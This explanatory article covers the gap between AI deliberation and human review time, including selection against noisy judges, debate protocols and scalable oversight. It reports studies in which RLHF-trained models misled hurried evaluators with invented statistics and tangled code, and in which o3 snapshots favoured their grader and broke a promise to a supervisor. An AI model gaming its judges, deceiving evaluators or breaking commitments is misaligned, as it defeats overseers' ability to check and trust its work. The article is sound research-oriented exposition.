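# Asymmetric deliberation time between AI systems and human reviewers

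## How much longer machines deliberate than the people who check them

AI systems now work on some tasks for minutes or hours, and a person usually has to decide whether the result is fit to use. The deliberation gap is the difference between the effort a machine puts into producing an output and the time a person takes to judge it. The gap matters for AI safety because human approval is often the last check before an output takes effect. Developers also train models on human approval, so training can reward errors that reviewers tend to miss.

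Ethan Mollick, a researcher who had early access to Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, wanted software that could compare human and AI ratings of messy research data. The model wrote a 19-page design document and built the program from it, working for nine and a half hours. One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* recounts that Mollick spent one hour with the result, spotted some errors and omissions, had the model correct them, and assumed that other bugs remained. In another project, the model and its helpers looked up more than 2,200 flights for a travel-time map, and Mollick wrote that the process would have been too long to be worth following.

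Runs of that length are still unusual. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures predate Fable 5, which Mollick saw work for up to a dozen hours at a stretch, so the longest turns have probably become longer since.

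The evaluation organisation METR publishes "time horizons", which differ from these running times because they are based on how long tasks take people. An agent with a five-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, but the agent may need much less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the current set of tasks gives no reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

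Clock time is a poor measure of the gap. Fable 5 hands parts of a job to other models that run at the same time, so one hour on the clock can hold many hours of machine work. A faster model can also finish sooner without doing less work. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newer model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use and scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75. It is more useful to compare speed (words written against words read), volume (items arriving against items a reviewer can examine) and search (drafts tried against the one draft shown).

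### Speed

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured 62 tokens per second for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It gives 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. A common rule of thumb is that a token of English prose is about 0.75 words. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions about long texts, gives passage lengths in the same ratio of words to tokens. Tokenisers differ, so the conversions that follow are rough.

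At 62 tokens per second, Fable 5.1 writes about 2,800 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates from 190 studies with 18,573 participants that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Fable 5.1 therefore writes about 12 times as fast as an average adult reads non-fiction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode for the successor model that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. If its normal speed is close to that of Fable 5.1, the successor could write nearly 30 times as fast as an average adult reads non-fiction.

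The twelve-to-one ratio overstates how much people have to read, since many of those tokens are hidden reasoning that no reader sees. But it also understates the work of checking, because a person can read a whole text without being able to judge it. Pang and colleagues paid people to read a passage carefully and then answer 20 questions about it, along with three follow-up questions about the quality of each question. The passages averaged 5,159 tokens, or about 3,900 words, which Fable 5.1 could write in under a minute and a half. Reading that many words takes about 16 minutes at Brysbaert's non-fiction rate, but the whole task took people 50 to 60 minutes.

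The amounts are smaller in everyday use. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one user instruction leads to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading all of that would take ten minutes. A typical session has about four such turns, so reading everything would take some 40 minutes. Users rated as experts got more text per instruction (3,200 words) than those rated as novices (600).

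Many users do not check each step. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose past 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So some of them had moved from approving every action to watching for problems, which is not obviously a worse way to supervise.

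### Volume

A reviewer can also fall behind because too many items arrive, no matter how long a machine takes to write each one. Software teams encountered this problem early. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and a colleague reads the change before it goes in. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that this arrangement worked by luck, because experienced engineers could read a change faster than junior colleagues could write it, so nobody had to plan for reviewers to keep up.

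Osmani describes one developer, Kun Chen, who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day by running 20 to 30 agents in parallel. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have 12 minutes for each. If we assume a proper review takes half an hour, that person's review capacity (the amount of output a reviewer or team can examine properly in a given time) is 16 pull requests a day. Pull requests would then arrive two and a half times as fast as one person could review them. Making the agents write more slowly would not help much, because a developer can run more of them.

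Chen has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated gate checks the changes before they merge. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone without a large team or a ten-year-old system to protect, but dangerous for most others.

Forty a day is extreme, but increases are fairly common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. OpenAI engineers used agents to build ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code, and InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes how they reviewed pull requests in batches. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's promotional account of how the company Rakuten uses Anthropic's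 models, says that agents there close issues roughly ten times faster, but acknowledges that adding more agents "doesn't add judgment."

### Search

Mollick saw the finished software but not the approaches the model had tried and dropped. Drafting effort covers all the work a machine does before the person sees the output: hidden reasoning, rejected drafts, and training against past judgements.

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest example. The system produces n drafts of an answer, a scorer rates them, and the person sees only the highest-rated one. The scorer may be the judge or a model that predicts what the judge would say. Suppose n is 64 and each draft is 500 words long. The machine writes 32,000 words, which would take a person more than two hours to read, and the reviewer reads 500 of them in about two minutes. The machine writes 64 words for every word the reviewer reads, and that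 ratio doesn't depend on how fast the machine writes.

Search also affects what kind of draft reaches the reviewer. If one draft in twenty contains an error that the reviewer would miss in the time available, a single draft carries a 5% risk. With 64 independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains such an error is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, and on average about three will. The reviewer sees only the draft that the scorer selects, so best-of-n sampling can still improve the result if the scorer ranks correct drafts higher. A scorer that misses the same errors as the reviewer can't do this reliably.

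Code review has a related difficulty. Agents weigh alternatives as they work, but Osmani points out that this reasoning is usually lost once the change is ready, so the reviewer has to reconstruct why the code looks as it does. He considers this a fixable fault in the tools, because an agent could attach a log of what it was trying to do and what it ruled out.

### How a quick judgement becomes a training signal

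In research on these gaps, the judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept an output or which side of an argument wins.

Judges' ratings affect more than the single decision because developers also use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. First, people rate a sample of outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

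*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this process. The first is correctness, which is what developers want. Experts without a time limit could establish it, but they are too expensive for large-scale training. The second is the ratings developers can collect, which come from individual people who are short of time. (In the paper's own experiment, evaluators had 3 minutes for a question about a long passage and 10 minutes for a computer program.) The third is the reward model's imitation of those ratings, which is what the language model is trained on. If hurried raters tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, the reward model can learn the same tendency and apply it to every output it scores, including those no person ever reads.

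RLHF and best-of-n sampling both search for outputs that a judge will approve. Best-of-n sampling chooses among finished drafts without changing the model. RLHF changes the model, so even a single draft reflects a great deal of drafting done during training.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides without hearing from an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert relies on one expert who may be unreliable, but the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time by design.

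Their experiment shows how such a protocol limits the judge's time. The debaters, human in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, had read a short story that the judge had not. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge chose when to stop and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Each extra round lowered the score by about as much as raising p from 80% to 83% would increase it. Sessions averaged around 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read, compared with about 18 minutes for the story.

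### The QuALITY dataset

The stories came from QuALITY, which many experiments on judging also use. Pang and colleagues built it from fiction, mostly older science fiction, and from magazine articles and other non-fiction. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers. The passages are too long for a hurried reader to finish, and obscure enough that few people will already know the answers.

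To find out which questions required real reading, Pang and colleagues ran a speed test. Five annotators saw the question and the options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to answer. At Brysbaert's rate for fiction, a person reads about 170 words in 40 seconds, less than 5% of an average passage. Questions that most of the five got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which holds 3,360 questions, almost exactly half of the total. Other annotators read the passages without a time limit, and a question stayed in the dataset only if a majority vote settled on one answer and most of these annotators found the question clear.

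Michael and colleagues describe the subset as questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly, but the dataset's own rule requires only a majority. When Pang and colleagues later gave a sample of questions to new readers without a time limit, the readers' majority answer was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the rest. Some HARD questions are difficult even without a time limit, or have a doubtful answer key.

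HARD questions are useful for experiments on debate because the judge starts out ignorant and a correct answer exists. But they can't be used to measure how much time helps in general. Pang and colleagues selected questions that hurried readers got wrong and patient readers mostly got right, which builds a large benefit from time into the sample. The full dataset is also skewed this way, since question writers earned bonuses for questions that landed in the HARD subset. Even so, about half of the questions fell outside it. If the five hurried readers had guessed blindly among four options, most of them would have been wrong on about 90% of questions, so either 40 seconds of skimming helped or the options gave some answers away.

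### Four views of the gap

Researchers and practitioners disagree about what follows from this. The most pessimistic hold that brief review rewards answers that only look right, so extra machine effort can leave the reviewer worse off. Advocates of debate think two well-matched machines can narrow a long dispute to a point small enough for a person to judge quickly. Another group would limit how many items a system may submit or how much text it may show, to keep its output within what people can review. Others, and to some extent Osmani, believe that reading everything is already no longer feasible. They would have machines do most of the checking and reserve human attention for the places where a mistake would do the most harm.

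## The view that brief review rewards answers that only look right

An answer can win a reviewer's approval by being good or by having faults that the reviewer doesn't notice. A reviewer with unlimited time and expertise would find the faults and approve only good answers. A reviewer with three minutes can see that the prose is clear and that the program runs on an easy input, but has to trust the rest. If developers optimise a system for that reviewer's approval, the system is not rewarded for getting the unchecked parts right, but it is rewarded for moving faults to where the reviewer doesn't look. Extra machine effort then goes into exploiting whatever the reviewer cannot check, and the shorter the review, the more goes unchecked.

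The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reviewers' approval may track quality well among ordinary answers but badly among answers that a system found by searching for answers that reviewers would approve. The argument doesn't assume that the system intends to deceive anyone.

Length is a familiar example. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), people who struggle to evaluate a complex answer may treat its length as a sign of thoroughness, and training then exploits that preference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long answer that a reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile of the responses it scored. The answer went through several steps of mathematical reasoning, as a good solution would, but it never reached the correct result and ignored the required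 format.

### A model of selection

Suppose a system writes n drafts and shows the judge the one that looks best, as in best-of-n sampling. The judge's perceived score for each draft is its true quality plus an error. Assume quality and error vary independently from draft to draft, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. If quality has standard deviation t and error has standard deviation s, the perceived score has standard deviation √(t² + s²).

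Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for 16 drafts and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning draft then has an expected perceived score of m·√(t² + s²). Part of that score is quality and part is error. For normal variables the expected split follows the variances: quality makes up t²/(t² + s²) of the score and error makes up s²/(t² + s²). Multiplying the winning score by each share gives:

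expected quality = m·t²/√(t² + s²)

expected error = m·s²/√(t² + s²)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same variance rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and describe it as a split of optimisation effort between real quality and noise.

In this example, t = 1, and s is 1 for a careful reader and 2 for a hurried one. These values are assumed, not measured.

| Drafts | Reading | Expected quality of the winner | Expected error |
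| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | careful (s = 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | hurried (s = 2) | 0.79 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | careful (s = 1) | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | hurried (s = 2) | 1.45 | 5.80 |

When a judge reads hurriedly, most of the drafting is wasted. The hurried judge needs 1,000 drafts to reach an expected quality of 1.45, while the careful judge needs about 30. The hurried judge also overrates the chosen draft. The draft that looks best out of 1,000 seems more than 7 points better than average, but four-fifths of that is error. Someone who knew how noisy the judgements were could correct for this by dividing the perceived score by five, but few reviewers can know this.

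Quality still rises with the number of drafts in both cases, so the pessimistic view is only partly right under these assumptions. Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are normally distributed, so a draft that scores 7 points above average is much more likely to combine some real quality with a large error than mediocre quality with an enormous one. A higher score is therefore always evidence of higher quality, although quality rises much more slowly than the score.

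The model's assumption that less time means larger errors needs testing in timed experiments. The model also has only one side drafting, but in a debate, best-of-n sampling can strengthen the arguments for both answers.

### How extra drafts can make the answer worse

Gao and colleagues needed thousands of measurements, and human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge, whose scores they treated as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitations' scores kept climbing.

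For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The KL divergence measures how far the selected outputs have drifted from what the original model would normally write. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. For n drafts, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly, from about 2.4 at 1,000 drafts to 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

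Larger reward models and more training data both improved gold scores, which fits the idea that a better judge can withstand more search. But the experiment involved no people, and a large reward model is an odd substitute for a person with more time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the experiment as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no reward model.

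As Gao and colleagues point out, normal errors can't produce that fall, so something in their experiment broke the assumptions. One possible explanation is that the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were rare but much less rare than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a judge who accepts only outputs above some perceived score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, quality has much thinner tails, and the two are independent, the expected quality of accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs as the judge raises that threshold. This happens because a very high score most likely comes from one extreme error. If the errors are light-tailed instead, expected quality grows without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

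A small calculation gives a sense of the effect. Take the careful judge from the table and suppose that one draft in 200, good or bad, happens to contain something that fools the judge completely and adds 10 points to its score. With 16 drafts there is only an 8% chance that such a draft is present, and expected quality drops slightly, from 1.25 to about 1.15. With 1,000 drafts there will be about five of them, and the winner is almost certain to be one. Expected quality is then about 0.8, where the table has 2.29. Adding drafts has made the answer worse. (With far more drafts quality would recover, because the judge would be choosing the best of many deceptive drafts. Under a true heavy tail there is always a larger error still to find.)

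Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze best-of-n sampling when quality has an upper limit. With normally distributed scoring errors, the winner's quality approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average, as if the system had picked a draft at random.

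They also found a case in which selection does worse than random. If the scoring errors are normally distributed but larger for bad drafts than for good ones, the highest scores come from the bad drafts because their scores are the most spread out. This case may best fit the pessimistic view. A plainly written correct answer is fairly easy to score, while a fluent wrong one could seem either nonsensical or brilliant to a hurried reader. In simulations of this kind, selection failed even with a judge whose rank accuracy was 83%. Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the highest-scoring drafts, which matter most. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

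### How often this happens with real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. When one of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a small Llama chat model, the scores looked approximately normal. That suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that the reassuring result for light tails still holds, and they construct a heavy-tailed example in which optimisation does harm.

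Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. Choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing one at random. Using the much larger Nemotron-340B lowered it by 7.6 points. A Starling model of the same size had shown a normal-looking spread of scores in the earlier test, so such a spread offers little protection.

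So real failures are uncommon at these budgets and concentrated in one domain. But a pool of 32 drafts cannot show what happens with 1,000, because it will rarely include an error that affects one draft in several hundred.

Training could be more exposed to reward errors than selection. Developers who use RLHF usually penalise drift from the original model, hoping this will keep the reward model's errors small. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward without limit, with almost no measurable drift, by rarely producing a hugely overrated output and otherwise behaving normally. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of this problem for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the reward can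 grow no faster than a power of log n.

### The experiment on hurried evaluators

Reward models only imitate human judgment, so a wrong answer that gets a high score from one might not fool a person. Wen and colleagues therefore tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. In one task, the model answered QuALITY questions by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued in writing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests for that problem (automatic checks of a program's output, 34 per problem on average).

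The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had 3 minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 sampled questions, without knowing which version had produced them. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct) only on questions that both versions got wrong.

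The experiments used three training signals. Two were reward models for QuALITY, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the model being trained received a reward if its code passed the two easiest tests.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
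| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than guessing at random. The evaluators were no less diligent after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

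The written arguments became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards it stuck to its answer, made subtler reasoning errors and cherry-picked or invented evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The programs changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. They had fewer of the obvious edge-case mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

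Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness to see whether any optimisation would have this effect. Those models got better at the tasks and their false positive rates rose much less, so the imperfect reward was the main cause. A detection method based on a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF models.

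### What the experiment leaves open

In the experiment, hurried evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Because every evaluator had the same time limit for a given task, the experiment can't show that people with an hour would have accepted fewer.

Time pressure also did not clearly shape the training. The people whose judgements trained the first QuALITY reward model had no time limit, while Chatbot Arena votes are usually quick, with Wen and colleagues suggesting a minute as typical. Yet the false positive rate rose by about the same amount with both signals, 24.1 points with the first and 23.5 with the second. The programming reward most closely resembles hurried review. Wen and colleagues based it on two easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched individual evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the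 evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem, which they found later when they tried to build on the experiment. The training code cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They estimate that the remaining text was too little to settle the answer for 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the language model's argument. The language model couldn't find most of the right answers and the reward models couldn't recognise them, so training could reward little except persuasive writing. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

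They then repaired the version that used general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original pattern seems to have depended on the older model as well as the missing text.

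Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three training signals. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, a milder form of the fault. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues regard the cuts as bugs, partly because the published paper never mentions them, but they still think the underlying risk is plausible.

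The reply has some merit, because a very short review amounts to judging without opening the source document. Wen's team defended the cuts to what the writing model could read on different grounds, saying that popular training software often truncates long texts and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may face the same problem. That may be realistic, but it has little to do with hurried review. In the original QuALITY experiment, the truth was mostly out of reach for both the writer and the training judge, so honesty had no advantage. In the repaired version, the training judge had the whole document and no time limit, and honesty was rewarded. The pessimistic view mainly concerns the case between these two, where a capable writer faces a judge who can check only part of the material. *When Your AIs Deceive You* addresses that case in theory, proving that deception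 is one of two ways in which RLHF can fail when evaluators observe only part of what happened.

### Newer experiments with model judges

Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, which are now old. More recent work finds a similar pattern in newer models, though with other models as judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school-level mathematics problems using verdicts from a judge model that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Zhou had suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which makes the set-up resemble a hurried review.

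The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, even though the other model's answer remained in view. Zhou then used a judge that worked independently of the proposed answer as the training signal, and the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. If people behave similarly, a reviewer might gain more from roughly attempting the problem than from rereading the proposed solution.

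*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that having judges reason before scoring didn't prevent models from gaming them. In a controlled study of tasks with no checkable answer, models trained with reasoning judges scored higher with a stronger "gold-standard" judge than models trained with judges that didn't reason. But they achieved those scores by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark.

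### Models that side with their grader

Selection can favor answers that exploit a judge's blind spots even if the model doesn't know a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates whether training also teaches models to act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Ordinary tests can't reveal this because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

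The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies indicates whose preference the model follows. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

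They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Many of the tests involved harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

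In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

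Models with a history of cheating on their tests responded even more strongly. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were only 2 and 15 points, so the effect varies widely between models. Newer systems also show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal traces of grader awareness, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

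These results matter for the selection model because it assumes that judging errors are random. An AI system that has learned what its grader checks can target those errors directly, so it may need far fewer drafts to produce an answer that exploits one. However, the results are only indirect evidence about hurried human review. The graders were automated and mostly scored code, and the experiments didn't vary how long they spent on an answer. An AI system might also behave quite differently when its reviewer is a person with three minutes rather than a set of unit tests.

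## The view that a short judgement can settle a long argument

In the experiments described so far, one AI system presented its work and nothing of comparable ability looked for faults in it. Advocates of debate would give a second system the same amount of time and reward it for exposing errors. If one system spends nine hours on an answer, another can spend nine hours attacking it, and the person only has to judge the point on which the two systems disagree. The deliberation gap would then do little harm, because the second system's effort would offset the first's.

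### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting.

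The main illustration in "AI safety via debate" is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure after each earlier statement.

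"AI Safety via Debate" argues that long arguments are usually long because they branch, and that a debate follows only one branch. In its example about choosing a vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and her opponent proposes Bali, and neither lists everything relevant to the choice. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. A judge can learn something about the other branches from the one debated only if both sides make their best moves. Similarly, a novice can't evaluate a professional's opening move in Go but can see who won the game, and the winner's moves were probably better.

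Both debaters can be copies of the same model, trained by playing against itself, so extra training strengthens both attack and defence. Most of the human effort goes into training, since a trained system can give its answer without a debate. Even during training, a reward model that imitates the judge could score most debates. This brings back the risk of optimising against an imitation, though Irving and colleagues expect that judging a debate is easier to imitate than debating.

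"AI Safety via Debate" reports measurements from one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits and no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were picked at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two debaters that could see the whole image then argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, simulating 10,000 continuations before each choice. With these pixels, the judge chose the true digit on 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest debater could argue for whichever false digit worked best. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

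In those experiments, the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its story as pixels appeared, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of its successful lies involved passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

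### What two debaters let a fast judge decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm to see how far debate could go in principle. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

Problems that such a judge can solve alone form the class P. If a more powerful system supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle the larger class NP. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. When a single AI system presents its work to a reviewer, the reviewer has the judge's role and must be able to check whatever the system presents.

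With an opponent, the judge can also decide whether some answer survives every objection. With another exchange, the judge can decide whether some answer has a decisive reply to every objection. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps.

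The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating choices, ending in a check that a fast algorithm can do. The debaters take turns making these choices, and the side arguing for the correct answer has a winning reply to everything the other side might say.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice claims 173. The judge asks her for a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Nobody could count the primes up to 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits, but two debaters who somehow knew the counts could settle a dispute about them in 1,000 rounds. The judge would need only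 some addition and one primality test.

The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take from it that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck.

### Cross-examination

The judge of the prime debate has to follow every round. With cross-examination, a rule from later work, the judge only has to look once.

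Suppose Alice adds up 1,000 invoices and writes down the running total after each. Bob checks the whole list and either accepts it or disputes one line, say invoice 417. The judge only has to add that invoice to the total before it and compare the result with the total Alice wrote after it. Bob wins if they differ, and otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's final total is wrong, there must be a first line where the running total is wrong. The total before that line is correct, so checking a single addition exposes the error. If every line is correct, any line Bob names will pass. Alice can't change her calculation to suit Bob's challenge, because all of it is on paper before he responds.

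*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines the rule more broadly, so that the debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from its input. A debater that adapts its story to each question risks its copies contradicting one another.

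### How many bits the judge must read

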